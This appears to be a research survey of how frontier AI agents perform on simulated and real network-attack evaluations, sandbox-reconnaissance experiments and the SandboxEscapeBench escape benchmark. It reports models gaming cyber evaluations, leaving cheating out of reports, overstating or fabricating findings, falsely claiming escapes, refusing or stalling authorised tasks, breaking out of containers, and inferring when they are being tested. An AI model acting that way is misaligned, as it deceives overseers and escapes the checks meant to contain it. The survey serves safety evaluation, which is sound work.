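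Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in April 2026. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it twice, and AISI later reported three completions without explaining the change. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the standard Wilson method. They are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. The newer version of Mythos Preview had twice as many full solves as the first, but their intervals overlap. The average number of steps completed gives a better comparison because it also counts partial progress. By that measure, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of Opus 4.6.

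In long attacks, small differences in reliability at each step also lead to large differences in how often an agent finishes. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.95^32, or about 19%. Under the same assumptions, it would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. A doubling in full solves, such as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview, may therefore require only a modest improvement at each step.

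Real attempts are more complicated than this, because an agent can retry a step until its tokens run out, and some steps are harder than others. If all the steps were equally hard, an agent that averaged 16 of them would finish the whole attack about a fifth of the time, and would fail ten times in a row only about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished in ten attempts, which is weak evidence that a few difficult steps stop most attempts. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which also suggests this.

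The number of steps an agent completes doesn't show why it stalled. AISI points out that the agent may lack the technical skill for a particular step, or may be unable to keep planning and working over such a long attack. The second possibility could include orientation failures, such as forgetting a machine it has already found. Reading the record of the attempt might reveal the cause.

#### Cooling Tower

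AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems to reach the industrial equipment.

Mythos Preview failed at first because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, where GPT-5.5 also got stuck. AISI therefore warned against concluding that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems. It had not reached the stage of exploring a controller, so its failure gave no evidence of how well it could do so.

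AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This is some of the best public evidence that an agent can find its way around a less common kind of system, though it comes from one simulation and the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Because the improvement came from an update to the same model, an organisation that tests a model once and relies on the result could miss a change like this.

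### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder network, which simulates the IT systems of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find.

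AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

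These results are much less likely to be due to luck than those from The Last Ones. By the same statistical method, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 76% on this network. The two Astra models' success rates are too close to rank, but GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper.

AISI says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed ideas about how the network might be vulnerable, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired tools when existing ones fell short. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks. An agent can get far on a network with a planted route by recognising the kinds of weakness designers tend to plant, but this helps much less when the designers have tried to remove every weakness they could think of.

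This does not necessarily contradict Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets, because the targets are probably too different to compare. A company network combines many systems, and its owner can make mistakes in how they fit together even if each one is well protected.

#### The set-up error

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI misconfigured the test and gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than it intended. The agents still had no credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the company.

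Because of the error, the test can't show whether the agents could have broken in from outside. The error affects the comparison with AISI's earlier networks less, because the agent also starts with some access there. The agents still had to work out how the network was arranged, obtain credentials and find a route that nobody had planted, though this may have been easier because they could see more of the network from the beginning. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold separately.

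AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this makes it easier to explore but leaves fewer ways in. Anthropic's and Google's latest models have no published results on Zero Energy.

### Defenders, noise and planted weaknesses

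One objection to these tests is that an agent has an easier job when someone has planted a weakness for it to find. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber have no planted route to discover. Zero Energy largely answers the objection, at least for the two Astra models, and FrontierCyber adds supporting evidence from real products. An agent in either test may still assume that the goal is achievable, which could encourage it to keep looking longer than a real attacker would.

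Zero Energy had automated security controls, an improvement on The Last Ones, but it had no security team to watch for intruders and respond, so the objection that nobody is defending the network still applies. If a team noticed an agent, it could disconnect a machine or change a password, and some of what the agent had learned about the network would no longer be true. Agents often struggled when an ordinary computer differed from what they expected, and they might struggle more against people who were deliberately changing the network.

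The lack of any penalty for noise is a related problem, particularly for measuring orientation. The quickest way to learn what a network contains is often to try many connections and logins, but on a monitored network each failed attempt might trigger an alert. AISI's ranges have generally had no penalty for this, so a high score may come from exploring in a way that would get an attacker caught. Thesis9 says Zero Energy shows nothing about whether a model could avoid detection.

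Irregular's evasion tasks provide some evidence of how well models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. A model can evidently get better at finding its way around without getting better at hiding. The tasks are small, though, and may not predict how an agent would behave during a 15-hour attack.

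AISI plans to add active defences to its networks. Until it publishes results from them, the evidence that agents can explore and compromise a network will be much stronger for networks without such defences than for networks with them.

### Cheating

A correct flag is good evidence of skill only if the agent obtained it in the intended way. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI counts any action outside the scope of the task as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. For example, an agent might find the answer in a part of the test system it was not supposed to touch.

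| Model | Share of test runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. In a separate article, The Decoder reports that AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Stronger models may still cheat more successfully.

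The figures do not measure how much cheating inflated the scores. Some attempts to cheat presumably failed, and in some runs the agent might have solved the task honestly. If cheating were spread evenly across the challenges, it could account for at most about 11 percentage points of GPT-5.5's 71.4% score on expert-level challenges. But agents may well cheat more on hard challenges, where honest approaches keep failing, so the effect on expert-level scores could be larger. Cheating is unlikely to explain the rise from no expert-level solves to about 70%, but it could easily affect comparisons between models that are a few points apart.

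Asking the models is an unreliable check for cheating. When AISI asked them afterwards about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Their written reasoning often did not mention cheating either. Agents in the experiment with planted modules also frequently left what had happened out of their final reports.

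An agent that cheats may have explored very well, since it has found something useful that the designers overlooked. It gets full marks if the test records only the flag, but discarding the run loses evidence of how much the agent discovered.

Evaluators' mistakes can make this worse. CyberScoop, a security news site, describes a challenge that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even wrote and ran code to do it. A person might have concluded that the challenge was broken and said so.

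Zero Energy only partly addresses the problem of cheating. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up a solution online, and there was no planted solution for them to bypass. These precautions do not rule out interference with the software that runs the test. The set-up error also makes cheating harder to define, because AISI had unknowingly given the agents access. Unless its instructions said otherwise, an agent that used this access had no obvious way to tell that the access was unintended.

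## Exercises and attacks on working networks

A simulated network contains little besides what the exercise needs. A company's or university's network has usually grown over many years, and an agent exploring it mostly finds things unrelated to its goal, such as printers, forgotten servers and settings that look wrong but exist for a good reason. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) points out that a company's internal network also mixes many kinds of service and has defences that change over time.

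Evaluators also have no complete list of the weaknesses in a working network. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) note in *From Controlled to the Wild* that this is true of realistic targets in general, so an evaluator who marks an agent's reports against a list may reject a genuine discovery. They recommend that experts regularly check the reports that match nothing on the list and add any that turn out to be real.

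### AISI's own research platform

In July 2026, AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its staff's cloud research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which ran on a staging copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data. The agents therefore had to deal with a real organisation's accumulated settings, though probably with less of the clutter from daily use.

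The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, which let them type commands on a virtual machine. Their goal was to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or obtain credentials. AISI tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses. In the second, an autonomous agent explored the running platform. In the third, a security researcher worked with a coding agent, approving each action and following up the best leads by hand.

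Both the autonomous agent and the researcher-led one found a serious misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Exploiting it took five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is plausible, because a reviewer checking one component at a time might find nothing alarming.

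One model found this weakness using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI does not say how many runs failed to find it, so the expected cost of finding it could be higher than £150. AISI did not name the models or publish scores, but it says that all of them found something worth fixing, that different models suited different methods, and that the most capable ones combined several flaws.

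Having the model read the source code produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises AISI had made deliberately. In other cases, another part of the code already prevented the problem, and the model had not checked. Of the three methods, this one took the least effort to set up but the most labour overall, because senior engineers had to spend so much time sorting through the reports.

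Other parts of the UK government had a similar experience with public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot in which nine organisations used agents to find 407 possible weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens. That is about £32 each, not counting the staff time needed to check them. Departments had already guarded against some of the weaknesses. The centre concluded that agents find possible weaknesses far faster than people can validate them.

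AISI's exercise also gives some evidence about how easily an agent's activity can be detected. AISI's simulated networks have generally not penalised agents for noisy activity. In the exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic. How an agent explores can evidently expose it, but only if the owner's monitoring is good enough.

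### A university network of 8,000 machines

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents with ten penetration testers, professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The target was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Lin and colleagues did not add or remove any machines for the study. The agents and the professionals all had a student's level of access. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and only the first ten hours of each agent's work counted.

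For the study, Lin and colleagues built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends out helper agents and keeps notes. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They tested one version with only GPT-5 and another with a mixture of models. The score for each finding depended on how hard the weakness was to find and exploit and on how much damage it could do.

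| Place out of 15 | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest-ranked professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-ranked professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
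| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with mixed models outscored nine of the ten professionals, but its exact place means little. A critical weakness earned eight points for severity alone, so one more or one fewer could have changed the order of second and third. The agents' lower accuracy is a clearer result. Across all the testers in the ranking, 69 of the professionals' 71 findings were valid, compared with 27 of the agents' 41. (Duplicates counted as invalid.)

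Three more agents found nothing and do not appear in the ranking. Two refused the task. The third, a research system called Incalmo, stalled while still exploring, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid plan. In the laboratory, Incalmo had reached its targets in 37 of 40 test environments, while the best rival system reached them in only 3, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, a news report on an academic review of 111 studies.

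Capture-the-flag results also poorly predicted how much the scaffold would matter. On Cybench, a public set of such challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 came seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent. An agent has little need to keep notes or divide its attention in a challenge on a single machine, but both become important on a network of 8,000. The simpler agents also stopped early. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours.

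Lin and colleagues emphasise that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

### False alarms and missed leads

In one of its false alarms, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a server with factory-set passwords, because the server's reply carried the standard code for a successful request. The server had in fact rejected the login and sent the agent back to the login page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded. A person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately. ARTEMIS's attempt to reproduce the finding may not have helped, because repeating the login would have produced the same reply. The review that Markovic describes found this kind of mistake in many studies, with agents accepting plausible output as proof that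 an action had worked. The review recommends that the model that carries out an action should not also decide whether the action succeeded.

Graphical interfaces also caused ARTEMIS to miss things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a Windows machine that they could control through a web page. ARTEMIS, which worked through typed commands, struggled with the page. It looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on. But working without a browser helped with one old server, whose page modern browsers refused to open because its encryption was out of date. The professionals gave up on the server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

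To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found. The hints had five levels of detail, ranging from only the machine's identity to detailed guidance, and ARTEMIS had up to two hours at each level. It found all four weaknesses at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS's main problem was spotting weaknesses, not exploiting them, but the results support this only loosely because ARTEMIS had just one attempt at each level.

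When the hints were vague, ARTEMIS tended to find something minor on the right machine, submit it and move on. A minor fault would not have led to the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge, but on a working network the agent has to judge for itself whether a discovery matters.

The study's agents had an easier time than a real intruder would, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped. The test was also shorter than professional ones, which usually last one or two weeks. The models date from 2025 and are far weaker than today's. Newer models are better at using desktop software, so they may have less trouble with graphical interfaces.

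*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared agents with people in offensive cyber operations. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. This is evidence of rapid progress, but newer comparisons do not settle how much has changed on real networks, including how often current agents raise false alarms on a network as large and untidy as the university's.

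### The 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers have also used agents on networks without the owners' consent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

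The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which misled it about what it was allowed to do.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

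These percentages measure the agent's share of the work. They are a poor guide to how well it went, because an agent that tries hundreds of dead ends increases its share without getting any further. Anthropic bases its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage.

The details of the intrusions provide better evidence of orientation. In one, Claude mapped the internal network and picked out databases and other valuable systems without human guidance. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, adds that Claude changed its approach when it came across internal systems it had not anticipated. Claude also kept track of its progress over several days, which agents often fail to do in long tests, though the operators' software helped by storing the state of the attack between sessions.

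Anthropic says Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no error rate, so we cannot tell whether Claude was more accurate than the agents on the university network.

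Similar operations have since become more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals, activists and other state-linked groups have adopted the same approach. Some operators gave an agent a general goal and left it to make sense of the victim's systems, which the operators often did not fully understand. People still usually chose the targets and reviewed the results. One criminal group's workflow retested each finding before adding it to a report, which suggests that attackers still do not trust agents' claims without checking them.

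### How working networks differ from simulated ones

Some errors occur in both settings. According to the review that Markovic reports, agents lose track of credentials, accounts and routes between stages of an attack, and most failures to move between machines happen because the agent's picture of the network is out of date. The same problem could affect an agent on a small simulated network, though a larger network has more to keep track of.

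When the irrelevant details of a real network mislead agents, the agents mostly misjudge what is important. They mistook deliberate design choices for flaws on AISI's platform, settled for minor faults on the university network and treated public information as secret during the espionage campaign. Agents have fewer chances to make these mistakes on a simulated network, because its designers include few irrelevant details and usually define success as reaching one particular system. A false finding in a simulation wastes time but does not count as a success, whereas one from a working network can remain in the final report until a person checks it.

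None of these studies ran the same agent on the same network with and without the clutter, so they cannot show how much of the difference the clutter causes. The models, scaffolds and definitions of success also differed between studies.

The amount of human direction also varied widely. On AISI's simulated networks, the agent worked alone after receiving its goal. ARTEMIS also worked alone, although a researcher watched it throughout and could stop it. In the espionage campaign, people made the decisions where a mistake about the network would have had the worst consequences, so its successes are evidence of what Claude and its operators could do together. The most useful comparison comes from AISI's platform, where an agent found the same misconfiguration with and without a researcher directing it, so human direction was not essential, at least in that case.

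### The missing failures

AISI can report that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The figures for the espionage campaign include the number of targets and a vague count of successes, but not the number of attempts. Five intrusions could have taken ten attempts or ten thousand, which would imply very different levels of skill.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes an activist who used Claude to get into at least 14 of 42 targets. It also describes a criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so averaging them would not give a typical success rate.

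Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* describes an attack that Amazon investigated, in which the attacker's tools often failed against well-protected systems. The tools showed signs of being written by AI, so these failures are evidence about software that a model helped write. An agent exploring the network itself might have adapted better.

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 (6.5%) had used a model to move between machines inside a victim's network, so most of the sample offers little evidence of how well agents find their way around one. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not detect and those who used other companies' models, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

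## Tests of the sandbox itself

In most of the tests so far, the sandbox was only the place where the agent worked. In spring 2026, AISI ran two experiments on the sandbox itself. One tested what an agent could learn about its surroundings from inside a sandbox, and the other tested whether agents could get out of one. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, an agent can identify the people running its sandbox without leaving it.

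### What OpenClaw learned from inside

AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on its research platform and prompted the agent to use its tools to find out as much as possible about how and why AISI had deployed it. At first, AISI blocked outside network access except through internal relays that passed the agent's requests to language models.

AISI reports that OpenClaw recovered five kinds of fact.

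| What OpenClaw worked out | Where it found the clues |
|---|---|
| The organisation running the sandbox | Domain names in network settings and security certificates |
| The full name of the employee operating it | A username in the container's settings |
| The cloud provider and the specific hardware | Hardware identifiers and version numbers |
| How AISI routes requests to language models and authenticates them | The agent's own configuration files |
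| A history of AISI's research | The names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained for its experiments |

Of OpenClaw's findings, AISI's research history took the most inference. OpenClaw got the list of models from a single request and used their names to reconstruct which topics AISI had studied and in what order. AISI says the chronology was accurate. In *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, a blog post from the security company NeuralTrust, Pignati (2026) adds that the later topics included evaluation awareness and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenClaw could therefore learn that AISI studied how models behave when they know they are being tested.

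By Pignati's account, OpenClaw read files, looked at the state of the system, sent requests and drew conclusions. It also found credentials, but these were short-lived and gave little access. He says it did not exploit any software flaw or leave its container, so this was not a breakout, despite the title of his post.

### What happened after each round of hardening

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round of prompting, and OpenClaw repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. Pignati describes three changes. AISI first hid the real credentials and revealing names behind a relay, but OpenClaw identified the institute from services it could still connect to directly. AISI then blocked direct connections. OpenClaw could still learn about the institute's research from a permitted service, so AISI restricted the kinds of request OpenClaw could send. Neither account describes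 what OpenClaw could still find after that.

Hiding a fact is difficult because it often appears in many places. Suppose an organisation's name appears in ten places on a platform, and the people removing it have a 90% chance of catching each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and an agent needs to find only one. The operator also cannot simply delete some clues, because they come from things the agent needs for its work, such as its connection to a language model.

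AISI gives two reasons for concern besides evaluation awareness. Some tests require an agent to use outside websites or services, and the agent could reveal what it has learned in its requests to them, either by following instructions on a malicious web page or through its own reasoning. Knowledge of the platform could also help an agent find something to attack.

The experiment involved only one agent, which AISI had asked to investigate, and one platform. Another organisation's platform might contain fewer revealing names. *AgentSpy* (2026) provides a little evidence about unprompted exploration. Two assessors looked for agent activity unrelated to the task. In five tasks, they found that the agent had started exploring its environment, for example by looking through the folders around its workspace, but this was far more limited than working out an employee's name.

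### What gives a test away

*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares the evaluation of agents with the analysis of malicious software, some of which checks for signs of an analyst's sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. An agent could use its tools to find similar signs: files left over from the testing software, running programs that show someone is monitoring the machine, or a clock that behaves oddly. With network access, it can also check what it has been told against the outside world. The article presents an argument without reporting an experiment, but other studies have found agents using clues of this kind.

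In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. In early trials, they inferred that it was a simulation because sensor timestamps counted up from zero, the crew had placeholder names and the clock stood still. One agent recognised the simulation software, BioSim, from its sensor names and reporting style. The researchers switched to calendar dates, gave the crew the names of living astronauts, made the clock advance a little with each action and removed the features that had identified BioSim. The agents then stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports, though the researchers caution that an agent could still suspect one without reporting it.

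An agent can also take a fault as evidence that it is being tested. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which recreated the circumstances of a real incident, describes an agent running GLM-5.2 that could not fetch a file because a relay was broken. The agent concluded that the task had been built to test it. It was right, but the evidence was weak, since relays also break on systems in real use. An agent that draws this conclusion too readily could treat a real company's server as an exercise.

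Removing clues does not necessarily help, because a computer in regular use accumulates unfinished files, program logs, and the accounts of staff who have left. If an evaluator strips all of this out, the agent finds a machine with tools and a task but no signs of earlier use.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much more common such bare machines are in tests than in ordinary work. Suppose 60% of test machines are this bare, compared with 10% of working machines. An agent that initially considered a test and real work equally likely should then put the probability of a test at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), about 86%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would vary with the job. Companies often start a nearly empty container for each piece of automated software work, so emptiness is weak evidence of a test there. It would be much stronger on a machine that the prompt describes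 as a hospital's main file server.

### When agents do not mention a test

Agents do not always notice they are in a test, or at least do not always say so. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), a study of how agents adapt when the reliability of their tools changes, searched the written reasoning of two models for references to a benchmark, test or experiment. DeepSeek V4 Pro made none in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, while MiMo v2.5 made 37 in 44,240, all within 8 of its 273 episodes. Remarks that a tool's results looked simulated were also rare, appearing in 0.01% of DeepSeek's pieces and 0.31% of MiMo's.

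Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a more direct check than searching for such remarks. They built a realistic test set-up and found that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish its records from those of real deployment. A convincing test is therefore possible, at least for those models. But an agent on a live machine can look for more clues, which makes it harder to fool than a model judging a finished record.

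These results are compatible with OpenClaw's success. OpenClaw was looking for information about its host on a platform that contained a lot of it. The agents in the other tests had different tasks and may have seen far fewer clues. How often an agent recognises a test therefore depends on its instructions and surroundings as well as the model.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks, to measure whether agents can get out of a sandbox. Each task puts an agent in a container with a deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which holds the flag in a file that the agent should not be able to read from the container. The researchers left no known weaknesses in the virtual machine itself.

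The prompt describes the task as an escape game. It includes the agent's location (a container), its goal (to reach the virtual machine outside) and the location of the flag, but not the weakness. The agent has permission to do anything necessary, so breaking out is within scope. In most tasks, it has administrator rights inside the container. It can reach the internet but has no search tool, and there is no monitoring to avoid.

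A specialist rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long a security professional would need to complete it. Two other specialists rated the tasks independently. Each pair of raters disagreed on seven to nine of the 18 tasks, but never by more than two levels.

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They later tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table gives the share of successful attempts for five of the models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the 100-million-token limit.

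| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 40% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0% | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
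| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 18% | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

### The original results

The strongest of the original models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in every attempt at levels 1 and 2, where the weaknesses are mostly misconfigurations, and in about 40% of attempts at level 3. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary from March 2026, notes that the benchmark's misconfigurations are common in practice and can easily occur in developers' tools and hastily built test software.

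Marchand and colleagues report no successes at level 4 or 5, but their full results show a 14% success rate for Opus 4.5 at level 5, from two successful attempts at a single task. Opus 4.5 had found a shortcut in that task during development, so it may not have succeeded in the intended way.

Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its attempts and never succeeded above level 2. GPT-5-nano escaped in 10%, and GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, each escaped in 16%. The smaller models could often exploit an obvious mistake in the settings, but they struggled when a breakout required several steps or adapting a known method to the container.

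Some low scores also reflect how readily a model stopped. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, about half the rate of the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before it ran out of tokens. About 46% of its attempts included language that resembled a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5 kept trying until it reached its token limit. GPT-5.2's score is therefore a poor measure of what it could have done if it had kept going.

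The agents also differed in how accurately they reported whether they had escaped. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in about 87% of its failed attempts and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 never submitted a wrong flag. On a real system, where there may be no flag to check, a model like DeepSeek-R1 could report a breakout that never happened.

Averaged over the tasks, the breakout rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added a similar number of percentage points. This pattern may not hold for any particular task. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

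### Mythos Preview and the limits of the public set

Marchand and colleagues had to update their results within two months of publishing the benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox at least once on every task. The researchers concluded that the public set of tasks could no longer measure the progress of the strongest models.

Mythos Preview got out in 84% of all attempts, but in only 3 of 10 at level 4. A model's success rate per attempt can be much lower than its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If a model has probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, which is about 67% when *p* is 20%. Mythos Preview succeeded just once in five attempts on one of the level 4 tasks, so another five attempts at it might easily all have failed.

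An attacker who can start again after every failure needs to succeed only once, while an agent in a working sandbox may get only one chance, particularly if its first attempt breaks the machine.

The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31, and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Marchand and colleagues found that the agents had caused these crashes by trying destructive methods, often early in the attempt, and could then no longer run commands. The researchers counted the crashes as failures because a crash on a real system would attract attention and stop the agent. In some of these attempts, the model may have known enough to escape, but it failed to predict or control what its actions would do to the computer it was using.

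The newer models could use up to 40 times as many tokens as the original nine, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. But Mythos Preview beat the other newer models under the same token limit. GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in 68% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 66%, and neither escaped at level 4.

The human difficulty ratings predicted Mythos Preview's performance poorly. It did far better at level 5 than at level 4. Level 4 had only two tasks, so the result could be due to peculiarities of those tasks, but Irregular's specialists also had trouble predicting which challenges GPT-6 Astra would solve.

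### Finding a weakness compared with using it

Marchand and colleagues also ran the tasks with a hint that named the weakness or its type, and they report the comparison for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The hint helped both models a great deal up to about 100,000 tokens, which suggests that finding the weakness was their main difficulty early in an attempt.

With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks and greatly reduced the number of tokens the model needed to succeed. Opus 4.5 could therefore exploit some weaknesses that it had failed to find. At the same budgets, GPT-5 did about as well without the hint as with it, because it either found the weakness on its own or could not exploit it even after being told.

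Marchand and colleagues suggest another explanation. GPT-5 may learn useful things about the container while it explores, and a hint may make it narrow its search too soon. They did not test this.

Hints seemed more useful to GPT-5 on the university network, where it used the ARTEMIS scaffold and found four weaknesses it had missed earlier. The size of the search may explain the difference. An agent with enough tokens can examine most of a container, but not 8,000 machines in the same detail. So a strong model that has trouble finding a weakness in a small sandbox may still break out, only later. This conclusion is tentative because the comparison covers only two models, both from 2025.

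### Four unintended ways out

During development, models found four unintended ways to get the flag. Marchand and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by studying the records of successful attempts, and changed the tasks to close the ones they found.

These shortcuts show that an agent can escape without finding the weakness its evaluators had in mind. They also show how easily mistakes get into a sandbox, since even specialists who were trying to leave exactly one way out left others. Someone setting up a container for everyday work would probably check it less carefully.

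### Planted weaknesses that were already public

One possible objection is that the benchmark only shows agents using planted weaknesses that were already publicly known. AISI acknowledges that every successful breakout in the original results used a public weakness. The models had probably read about many of these in training, so some successes may have relied more on memory than on investigation.

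Planting known weaknesses let Marchand and colleagues confirm that every task had a solution and give every model the same problem. An agent can also escape a real sandbox by remembering a known weakness, since operators do not always install security updates promptly or choose safe settings.

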